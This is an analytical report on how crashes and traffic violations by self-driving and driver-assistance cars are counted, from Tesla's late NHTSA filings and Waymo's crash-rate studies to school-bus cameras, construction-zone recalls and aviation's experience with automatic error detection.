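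These counts don't reliably rank the makers by safety, partly because Tesla's cars send far more crash data to the company than other makers' cars do. Telematics was the source for 83 per cent of Tesla's reports, against roughly a quarter of everyone else's. Without it, Tesla might have reported as few as 415 crashes, although it would surely have learned of some of the other 2,024 another way. Tesla owners may also use their automation more, or crash more often while using it. The counts aren't enough to separate these explanations, because no maker has to report how many miles its customers drive with the system on.

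The NTSB thought the gap was too large to come only from differences between the systems. Of the 2023 models from nine other big carmakers, 54 per cent had the lane-centring feature that Level 2 needs, so many other cars could have had such crashes. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses part of the problem, and recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of any crash that meets the order's criteria. That would help more than a tighter deadline, because a deadline has no effect until the company knows about the crash.

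### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's figures show what telematics can find, but its system has also failed. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, an inquiry into whether a company is following the rules, titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). According to the query, Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch, and others came in gradually. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

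NHTSA followed up on 25 September with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists 123 possibly late reports. That is about 5 per cent of all the Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by the end of the year. NHTSA asked for a history of outages and details of faulty communication modules in the cars. It had also received allegations that Tesla was not reporting some crashes that customers had described in claims, and asked for a list of them.

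In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped its demand for a list and instead asked what Tesla does when a customer or a lawsuit alleges a crash that Tesla's own data don't confirm. An allegation is enough to trigger a report, so a company that dismissed allegations its telematics didn't confirm would leave out the crashes in which the telematics had failed. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper and which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla may have a good reason, for instance that nobody had alleged that the automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. But a driver being drunk would not be a good reason, because the order applies regardless of who was at fault.

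Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer fully or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Neither the reply nor an outcome appears to have been published. The query is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and a data fault that the company found and repaired is a plausible explanation. Still, NHTSA asked in October whether Tesla had finished going through its "older data", so the agency thought Tesla might not yet have cleared the backlog.

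A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and a software repair can't fix that. NHTSA left such cases out of its question about communication faults because it was asking about parts that didn't work as designed. Police and reporters will notice most of these crashes, but they usually can't tell whether the automation was on.

Late filing also distorts trends. Counting reports by filing date creates an apparent surge in crashes when a company repairs its database. Counting by crash date avoids this, but always makes the most recent months look safer than they were, because their late reports haven't come in yet.

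Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, which use a shorter window than NHTSA's order. They count a crash in the automation figures only if the automation was on within the five seconds before impact. If the driver took over from the automation ten seconds before impact, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA if it was serious enough, but its own automation figures leave the crash out. Tesla supplies both the crash counts and the mileage for these statistics, so they can't serve as an independent check on its filings.

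### What the carmakers want changed

The industry wants a five-second window to apply to everyone. In a letter to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association, pointed out that a United Nations regulation on driver assistance already uses that window. NHTSA kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

The evidence so far does not settle how long the window should be. A long window includes ordinary human driving. Teoh and colleagues found that in 107 of 977 Level 4 incidents, a person had been driving for longer than a last-second rescue would take. A short window leaves out crashes in which the car handed control back to a driver who was not ready. Companies could instead report how many seconds before impact the automation switched off, so anyone could apply the window they preferred.

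The Alliance's larger request was to end Level 2 reporting. Its members have to check every crash they hear about, and in 2018–2022 carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of injury, death and damage a year under another rule. Checking crashes is a real burden, and it will grow as Level 2 spreads. The Alliance argued that the other rule and owners' complaints would still give the agency plenty of data. But only two of Ford's 35 reports began with a complaint to NHTSA, which suggests that complaints alone would be a poor replacement. NHTSA kept the requirement, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

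The Alliance objected that the filings lack mileage and are not good enough for valid comparisons. NHTSA agreed that the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and for that reason refused to add mileage to it. It also turned down requests for independent verification because this would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. It compares the filings with police reports, news stories and complaints to see whether any are missing. This is a sensible way to check whether a company reported a crash, but a weaker way to check whether the company described it truthfully, as Cruise's misleading account of its 2023 crash showed.

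Outsiders can check less than NHTSA can because companies may ask the agency to withhold the crash narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. Readers can't tell whether crashes cluster after a software update if the version is missing, and they may not be able to tell a scratched bumper from a serious collision without the narrative.

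### Turning filings into a crash rate

To compare the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers, a researcher needs the miles driven by each and a count of the same kind of crash for each. The filings provide neither. Among researchers outside the industry, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety went furthest in filling these gaps, and their steps show how much work it takes to turn filings into a crash rate.

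Their 977 incidents came from 1,692 records, many of which were duplicates or updates. They removed 239 incidents that were not on a public road, were not crashes or did not involve active automation, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

Most of these were too trivial for a human driver to have reported. The three researchers read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, together 22 per cent of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

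| Number | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless crashes | 64 | Waymo's filings, sorted by Teoh and colleagues |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 50 million | Waymo, voluntarily |
| Human drivers' crashes | About 900,000 | Police reports in Arizona, California and Texas |
| Human drivers' miles | 222 billion | The Federal Highway Administration |

Excluding freeways, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

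Waymo supplied both the crash count and the mileage for its own cars. Its 64 crashes would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. An error that large seems unlikely in a figure that the company publishes by city and year.

The sorting of crashes is a weaker part of the comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their final sample. Waymo's crash rate would be 88 per cent below that of human drivers if they had counted only the 25 crashes that definitely qualified, and well above it if they had counted all 372. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the crashes, or 55 per cent, qualified.

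Police involvement allows a rough test of how the study classified crashes. The filings mention it for 68 per cent of the crashes judged reportable, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the rest. The researchers rightly took this as a sign that their coding was consistent. But the last group is so large that its 16 per cent amounts to about 92 crashes, slightly more than in the other two groups combined. If the same share holds for the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers set aside, about 49 of those involved the police. Adding them would bring Waymo's total to 113 and shrink its advantage from 68 to about 44 per cent. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since an empty robotaxi in the road may attract police who would not have come for an ordinary scrape. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how the researchers judged the narratives, though they would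 have to have judged them very badly for it to disappear.

Waymo's crash rate is still much lower than the human rate after adjusting for the mix of cities. Los Angeles accounts for about 41 per cent of the human drivers' miles but only about 10 per cent of Waymo's. Applying each city's human rate to the miles that Waymo drove there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer. Its rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. The human data cover whole urban areas, and a closer geographic match might change these figures. The San Francisco area, for example, includes Oakland, where Waymo was not operating.

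The gap was wider for crashes with injuries, with 81 per cent fewer per mile. Part of the reason is that nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. The study found no deaths, but this is weak evidence, because the human rate would produce only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about a third. The data on cyclists are even more limited, with three crashes and an interval that runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to well over three times it.

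Waymo's own research reaches similar conclusions by other methods. Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from the company's study of 56.7 million driverless miles, by Kusano and colleagues (2025). That study adds an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report, rather than excluding minor Waymo crashes. It also looks separately at crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which people seldom hide. Waymo supplied the data on its crashes and miles, and did the analysis. An earlier Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, put the company's crash rate 55 per cent below that of human drivers.

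Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study that Waymo published, compared liability insurance claims against its cars over 25.3 million miles with claims involving human drivers. People outside the company make these claims, so the count doesn't depend on what Waymo decides to file with NHTSA. But claim counts differ from crash counts, because people don't claim for every crash, and a car that others often run into may have few claims against it.

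Teoh and colleagues regard the agreement between methods as stronger evidence than any one study. This is true for how the studies sort crashes and make the human comparison, but they are less independent on exposure because they all use Waymo's mileage. An error in that mileage would bias all of their results in the same direction.

No such rate exists for most other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were at least possibly reportable, but without similar mileage data, that number can't be compared with Waymo's. The rates that outsiders can calculate are also likely to make the industry look safer than it is, because companies with poor records have less reason to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to forbid companies to black out entire crash narratives.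 They also doubt that people can keep reading the narratives by hand. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 Level 4 crash reports a year, about three times the 1,692 records the study drew from three and a half years.

Level 2 filings are even less suited to calculating a crash rate, because both the miles driven and the share of crashes that makers hear about are unknown. Researchers can instead compare cars that have a Level 2 system with the same or similar models that have only crash-avoidance features. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute study that did this for Nissan and BMW cars from model years 2013 to 2019 and found no lower crash rate with Level 2. This comparison doesn't rely on makers' reports, but it includes driving with the system off, and owners may seldom switch it on. A crash rate for the miles driven with the system on still requires the maker's own data.

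## What do police, cameras and bystanders show about self-driving cars?

If a self-driving car runs a red light, blocks a fire engine or drives into a construction site but hits nothing, its maker usually doesn't have to file a crash report with NHTSA. The public learns about such events mostly from police officers, fixed cameras, passengers and bystanders. Their records are patchy, and some reach the regulator only through the company.

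### California's police notices

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have had a form for traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer of the self-driving technology. The officer can do this without a crash or complaint, and without knowing why the car did what it did. If the driving reasonably led the officer to believe that the car was a danger to others, the officer can mark the notice for priority review.

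After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hand it to someone the company sends to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer delivers it to an address listed in the company's plan for dealing with emergency services. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if it has the priority mark.

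The officer therefore observes the event and decides that it counts, but the company passes the report to the regulator. The DMV's instructions don't ask the officer to send a copy, so if a notice went missing, the DMV might never learn of it. The deadline also starts when the company receives the notice, and it isn't obvious when that happens if an officer leaves it in an empty car. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a Waymo car was driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windshield. Sending a second copy straight to the DMV would address both problems at almost no cost.

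Under the instructions, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company fails to forward a notice on time, but there is no fine for the violation itself. A notice can still lead to restrictions, because rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather it drives in when public safety requires it. A company therefore has some reason to withhold a damaging notice and a strong reason not to get caught doing so, though how strong depends on whether anyone compares the DMV's files with police records.

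The DMV appears not to have published a count of the notices so far. A low count would be hard to interpret anyway, because officers may not bother with the form.

It is hard to judge from tickets how well self-driving cars follow traffic rules. San Francisco issued Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and 4,131 more by 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The daily rate rose from about 11 to about 21. The cars may have become worse at parking, but Waymo may also have had more of them in the city, or wardens may have become stricter. Illegal turns are harder to catch than illegal parking, because an officer has to be watching when the car turns, while a parked car is still there when the warden comes by.

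Other states don't need a new form if their police can send the company an ordinary citation. Police in Austin and Atlanta have done this after Waymo cars passed school buses, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Blad that federal law sets standards for vehicles and not for drivers, so each state legislature has to decide how traffic law applies to a computer that drives. A violation that leads to a notice to a licensing agency in one state may therefore lead to a fine in another, and a combined count of the two would mean little. One advantage of an ordinary citation over California's notice is that the police who issued it can count it themselves.

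### Bus cameras in Austin

Austin's school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how the footage leads to a citation. A program picks out apparent violations and sends the video to BusPatrol, the contractor that runs the system. BusPatrol's staff discard clips that don't look like violations. The district's police then decide which of the remaining clips show violations and mail citations to the cars' registered owners.

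This system treats all cars alike and doesn't rely on anyone being shocked enough to complain. But the district recognised its problem with Waymo only because of the incident in Atlanta that led NHTSA to open its investigation in October 2025. The district then went back through its footage and found Waymo cars passing its buses as far back as the first week of classes in August. By early December it had 20 cases.

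Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said none of this had come from the bus drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If the drivers reported none of the 20 passes, their reporting rate was probably below 14 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of no reports would have been under 5 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Bus drivers are about the best human witnesses available, but they also have children to watch. The district has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so one more passing car may not have seemed worth reporting.

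Publicity affected how thoroughly the district searched its footage, but not what the cameras had already recorded. Stored footage is therefore easier to interpret than complaints, because a news story may prompt people to report things they would have ignored a month earlier.

A lack of footage is harder to interpret. Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where the school district told Blad that it had no documented traffic violations around its buses. This is weak evidence that Waymo cars drive safely around those buses, unless the buses carry similar cameras and somebody has searched the recordings for Waymo cars.

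### What the dates reveal about Waymo's repair

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo blamed an August software release that reached most of its cars only in mid-September, and the earliest of the 12 citations in the report dates from 25 September. The schools' records start earlier, with Austin's first cases in August and nine violations in Atlanta since May, according to Blad. The August release can't explain a violation in May, so Waymo's cars must have been passing school buses illegally for more than one reason, and the recall dealt with one of them.

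Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that its updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed. But Waymo told NHTSA that it was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars with the old software and would not be a fair test of the repair.

That excuse doesn't apply to the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which came after the update and the recall and brought the total to 24. To help Waymo, the district had also provided seven buses of different makes in early December for a four-hour session in its parking lot, to which Waymo brought two cars. A remote worker's mistake contributed to the January violation, but Waymo has given no public explanation for the three in December. Blad reports that on 19 December the car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared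 to cross the road to the bus. Waymo had correctly said in its recall report nine days earlier that no collisions had occurred, but footage of where the children were standing is better evidence of how dangerous the passes were.

The cameras prove that the update did not stop every illegal pass, but it is less clear whether the update reduced them. Most of Austin's 24 cases seem to date from before the update, which fits Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin that its performance had improved materially. However, the numbers are small, and the period after the update includes the Christmas holidays.

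In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of came after the update, which seems to point the other way. Austin's count to mid-January can't account for that majority, so the later incidents probably come from other cities or from the rest of the school year. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on a small blog about AI failures, reports that the total is hidden in the public version of the document that opened NHTSA's new inquiry. Outsiders therefore can't check this explanation or tell whether NHTSA means a majority of 30 incidents or of 300, which would be very different findings.

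### Is a fleet a repeat offender?

Pickford conceded that Waymo's 24 violations, out of more than 7,000, looked like "a small drop in the bucket". But he argued that Waymo had repeated the violation, while about 98 per cent of the drivers who received a stop-arm violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

This comparison is flawed because a human driver drives one car, while Waymo runs the same driving program in many cars at once. Suppose a person wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500, and meets ten more after the first citation. About 98 per cent of such drivers would not get a second citation, even if they had learned nothing from the first. A fleet that drove equally well and met 5,000 stopped buses would get about ten citations. These numbers are invented, except for the 98 per cent, which is the district's figure. One would expect that figure if most people rarely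 meet a school bus.

Pickford's point still has some merit. A citation can make a person more careful, and presumably does so for some of the 7,000, but a driving program stays the same until engineers change it, and then it changes in every car. The fair equivalent of a second offence is therefore a violation after the company has announced a repair. By that standard, Waymo had reoffended at least four times in Austin by mid-January.

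A better comparison would divide each kind of driver's violations by the number of stopped buses they encountered. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". He gave no exact number, no figure for Austin and no definition of an encounter. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000 a week, Waymo's cars had between 40,000 and 180,000 encounters in the roughly 20 weeks from the start of term to mid-January. Austin's 24 violations and Atlanta's nine would then amount to one violation per 1,200 to 5,500 encounters.

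That range understates Waymo's violation rate, because it divides the violations found in two cities by encounters in the whole country. If a tenth of the encounters were in Austin, which is a guess, the rate there was between 1 in 170 and 1 in 750. Nobody has a comparable rate for human drivers. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often drivers stopped for the buses. Peña was confident that Waymo's cars do better than people around school buses, and Pickford thought that children were less safe when a Waymo passed, but neither published a figure that would settle the question.

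The Austin cameras might show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more or less often than other cars do. If the recordings include cars that stopped properly, a reviewer could take a random sample of bus stops and count how many cars in each group waited and how many went past. Both rates would come from the same streets, hours and cameras, and Waymo would not have to supply anything.

### Construction zones on the freeway

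School buses in Austin carry cameras, but a freeway lane closed at night may have no witnesses except the people working in it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and filed on 17 June 2026, lists 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

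The public had heard about one of the 13. A passenger in a Bay Area car posted a video of the ride, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger that evening, recalled the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. It happened again on a slightly smaller scale in November, when Waymo filed another recall on the 19th. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) give the figures from that recall.

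| When (2026) | Entries into closed lanes or zones | What the public knew before Waymo's recall filing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Apparently nothing |
| 19 April | 5 | Apparently nothing |
| 18 May | 7 | One passenger's video |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | California's account of three cars on 5 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Apparently nothing |

People outside the company had made at most four of the 24 entries public, and three of those four may have originally come from Waymo. A count of such events based on news stories and videos would have been too low by a factor of six or more.

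Waymo's own count may not be complete either. In the June filing, it said its safety committee had considered the 13 "and other events", which it did not describe. It also said one cause was the software's failure to recognise that the car was in a construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise the zone probably won't record that it entered one, so a search of the logs could miss the event. Road crews can notice the car even when its software doesn't recognise the zone. Highway agencies also know in advance where and when they will close a lane, at least for planned work like the Phoenix closures. Anyone who compared those schedules with the tracks of Waymo's cars could find the entries without relying on the software to recognise the zone, but the agencies and Waymo would have to supply the data.

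Press reports can also obscure who supplied the evidence. The Washington Times attributed the June account to NHTSA, "in its report", and Wilkins did much the same with the November one. A reader could easily conclude that a federal agency had investigated and found 13 events, when Waymo had found and listed them itself.

### Do recalls follow publicity?

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman pointed to a pattern in Waymo's recalls for construction zones, flooded roads and school buses. Each time, he wrote, Waymo tried a quick fix, more incidents followed, and Waymo issued a recall only after prominent news stories, although it had known of several events over weeks or months. He added that correlation is not causation but called it "a bad look for Waymo".

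The June filing partly addresses his point. Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, a day after the group of five and four weeks before the passenger's video. It restricted freeway driving until it had put some precautions in place. On 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events, the committee met again and restricted freeway driving a second time. A company representative also said Waymo had "proactively notified state and federal regulators", as eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports.

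So Waymo had begun to act before the press coverage, if its chronology is accurate. But Koopman's complaint was about recalls, and the dates support it. The six events in April led to a review but no recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, three weeks after the video. Koopman also argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, and Waymo's chronology lists nothing between the first event and the meeting nine days later.

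The dates can't show that publicity caused the recall, because the seven events of 18 May were themselves a good reason for one. They were the largest group so far, and they happened in a second city after the company had put precautions in place. Serious incidents on the road lead to both videos and recalls. Isolating the effect of publicity would require cases with only one of the two, such as a recall for a problem that nobody outside the company had noticed, or a notorious video with no recall after it. Minutes of the committee's meetings would help more, but the company would have to release them.

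Koopman's pattern does establish that Waymo's first repairs failed repeatedly, but he needed Waymo's filings to show this. On 2 July, Waymo filed an amended version of the June report with NHTSA, stating that every car capable of driving without a human had received new software by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. The eleven entries in October and November came after that update.

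### The November ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars, until an officer blocked its way. Someone in the front row of the waiting traffic filmed it. The clip had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November, and the Highway Patrol confirmed what it showed, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

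The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that both November events had contributed to the order. The public learned of the order only on 17 November. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove to the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways.

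In the statements that KQED and Potter quote, the DMV did not explain how it had learned of either event. It could have learned of the Interstate 280 incident from the Highway Patrol, whose officers were part of it and could have issued one of the new notices, or from the clip, which was in the local news by the day of the order. There seems to have been no famous video of the Route 101 event. The DMV could have heard about that one from road workers, the police or Waymo, which says it had notified regulators about similar events in the spring. If it was Waymo, the company's own report did more to take its cars off the freeway than anything an outsider filmed. If it was the road workers, California has a useful source of reports that it ought to make permanent. The DMV could clear this up by publishing, with each order, when and from what source it first heard of each event.

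Waymo's public remarks were less informative than its filings. Around the time of the ban, it described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Two days after the ban became public, it told NHTSA about the eleven entries since 1 October. The last three came after a software update on 6 November that was supposed to reduce such entries. Waymo seems to have provided better evidence when it was legally required to describe a defect than when reporters asked it questions.

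News coverage of the two events also shows how easily counts based on outsiders' records can go wrong. Maxwell dated the Interstate 280 incident to Tuesday, which would be 10 November, while Potter dated it to Friday the 6th. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, confused the passenger's video from May with the 5 November incident involving three cars. A database that relied on these articles could easily list one incident twice and merge two others.

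### Fire crews, hotlines and Tesla's owners

Emergency services record events that a developer may not consider failures, such as a car stopping as a precaution in front of a fire engine because its software is uncertain. San Francisco's fire department had its crews write up such encounters, and by August 2023 its chief at the time, Jeanine Nicholson, had reported 55 for that year. These logs come from trained people who have no stake in the company. They probably miss some of the worst cases, since a crew at a serious fire has little time for paperwork, and they don't include the times a robotaxi got out of the way.

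Calls to a city's complaint line are less reliable because they depend on whether people know the number and expect anyone to act. They are most useful for stranded cars, which stay in place long enough to draw repeat calls.

With Level 2 systems the most important outsider is the owner, who is sitting in the car. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced Level 2 system. By early December it had counted at least 80 alleged violations, such as running red lights and crossing into the wrong lane:

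| Source | Alleged violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | 62 | 78% |
| Tesla's reports to NHTSA | 14 | 18% |
| The press | 4 | 5% |

Owners supplied more than four times as many cases as Tesla did, despite the company's extensive telematics. The main reason is probably that Tesla didn't have to report a car that ran a red light without hitting anything.

Police records would not have filled the gap, because an officer who sees a Tesla run a red light will normally ticket the person behind the wheel, and the ticket won't record whether that person or the software was driving. Owners know, but they have a reason to blame the software for their own violations. They also have a reason to keep quiet when the software was driving, because supervising the car was their job. Checking a complaint usually means asking Tesla for the car's data.

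### Causes, near misses and uneventful miles

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. To a bystander, the car would have seemed to disobey the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo says the car did follow the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. If so, the fault lies more in the car's memory than in its obedience, and engineers would repair it differently. Only the car's recordings, which Waymo has, could show this.

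Witnesses also have trouble judging how much worse an event could have been. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Witnesses could say that the car braked hard, but they could hardly tell by how much, and they could not know what a different driver would have done. Federal investigators can check the measured braking speeds against the car's data, but the 14 mph estimate depends on a model of a human driver that Waymo chose.

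Some near misses have no witnesses. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not get through. Waymo described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A passenger might have filmed it. Robotaxis spend part of their time driving empty between fares, often at quiet hours, so outsiders will miss much of what they do then, and the events they miss may differ from those they see.

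Uneventful miles leave even less of a record. People don't call a hotline when a robotaxi stops properly for a school bus, and police have no form for reporting that a car obeyed a hand signal. Any rate based on police notices, tickets or complaints therefore needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, from another source. In California, that source will be the mileage that companies now have to report to the DMV, so a rate of notices per mile will depend on the manufacturer both to report the miles and to hand over the notices.

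## What has aviation learned from comparing self-reports with outside observation?

For decades, aviation has collected crew and controller reports, instrument data and observers' accounts of the same flights. Researchers can compare these records to estimate how much people leave out when they report on themselves.

### Four ways to learn about a flight

Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and sends the reporter a dated receipt. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, later pursues the case, the receipt normally protects the reporter from a fine or a suspended licence, provided they filed within ten days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.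 NASA warns against calculating rates from these reports, because nobody knows what share of events people report. The reports are most useful for learning that a problem exists and how it looked to the pilots.

Airlines run their own safety-action programmes, which send reports to people who can fix the problem. A committee decides whether to accept each report, and acceptance gives the reporter immunity from punishment. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calls this immunity a distinguishing feature of these programmes. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP).

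In flight-data monitoring, software searches the recordings from routine flights for events such as an aircraft coming in too fast, so detection doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Because the monitoring also covers uneventful flights, an airline can work out how often these events happen. But the recording won't show that a late instruction from a controller had rushed the crew.

In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the crew's errors and the difficulties they faced. Observers find errors on most flights, but crews file no report for most flights. Much of that difference is innocent, because crews miss some errors and correct others so quickly that they hardly seem worth reporting. Crews may fly more carefully when someone is watching, so the observers' error rate is more likely to be too low than too high.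 The equivalent for robotaxis would be independent observers riding on a random sample of trips.

### When radar replaced the controller's word

The FAA called it an operational error when an air traffic controller's mistake let two aircraft get closer than the required minimum distance. The centres that handle high-altitude traffic had detected these errors automatically for years, but nearly 300 facilities handling traffic near airports relied on controllers to report their own.

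The FAA had good reason to distrust facilities' reports of their own errors. Managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility had "routinely and intentionally" classified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events, according to AINonline's *Washington Report* (2008). The FAA removed the manager and assistant manager and sped up the installation of software there that uses radar data to detect aircraft flying closer together than allowed.

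On 30 January 2012 the FAA introduced new reporting rules together with this automatic detection. The national count rose from 1,895 errors in the year to September 2011 to 4,394 in the following year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The new system also took in more reports from people who no longer feared punishment, and controllers may have made more errors that year, so the rise doesn't show that they had been hiding more than half of their errors. Nobody seems to have published exactly how much each factor contributed. Even the size of the rise is uncertain, since The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Department of Transportation's inspector general expected only about 2,500 errors for the same year.

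Between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, reported air traffic errors rose by 53 per cent, from 1,234 to 1,887, which the FAA attributed mostly to better reporting. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested that explanation by looking at the high-altitude centres. These centres already had automatic detection, so a new willingness to report should have made little difference to their count, but it still rose by 39 per cent.

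| Where the additional errors came from | Errors | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres, which already had automatic detection | 136 | 21% |
| Landings in Southern California that the FAA reclassified as errors | 147 | 23% |
| Everything else at facilities near airports | 370 | 57% |

If the increase at the centres was real, better reporting could explain at most the 370 errors in the last row. But if errors near airports also rose by 39 per cent, that would account for about 340 of the 370 and leave only about 30 for better reporting. Better reporting therefore explains between 5 and 57 per cent of the overall rise. The upper limit could be higher, because FAA staff had also become stricter about controllers who didn't notice that a pilot had misheard an instruction, and that may have raised the centres' count too.

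Severe errors offer another check, because they are harder to overlook. Errors in which aircraft kept less than 34 per cent of the required distance apart rose from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. This suggests a real deterioration, although there is a 5 to 10 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 37 to 55.

Decisions about what to count as an error had effects as large as either of these. The 147 Southern California landings were counted as errors because the FAA's safety overseers withdrew a waiver that had allowed aircraft to land closer together. In August 2011, controllers in Charlotte let 157 flights use a runway while a disabled airliner stood partly inside its protected area. The FAA first counted these as errors, then reclassified them as non-events. If it had kept them as errors, the 2011 total would have been about 9 per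 cent higher than the 2010 total instead of almost equal to it.

Automatic detection moved the bottleneck from noticing errors to reviewing them. The official count was about five errors a day, but the FAA expected 600 to 900 additional reports a day once its staff went through the alerts from every facility. It had 16 people to review them, or roughly 40 to 55 reports each per day. They investigated only cases in which the aircraft had kept less than 70 per cent of the required distance, so where the rule was three miles, they would not look into an alert at two and a half.

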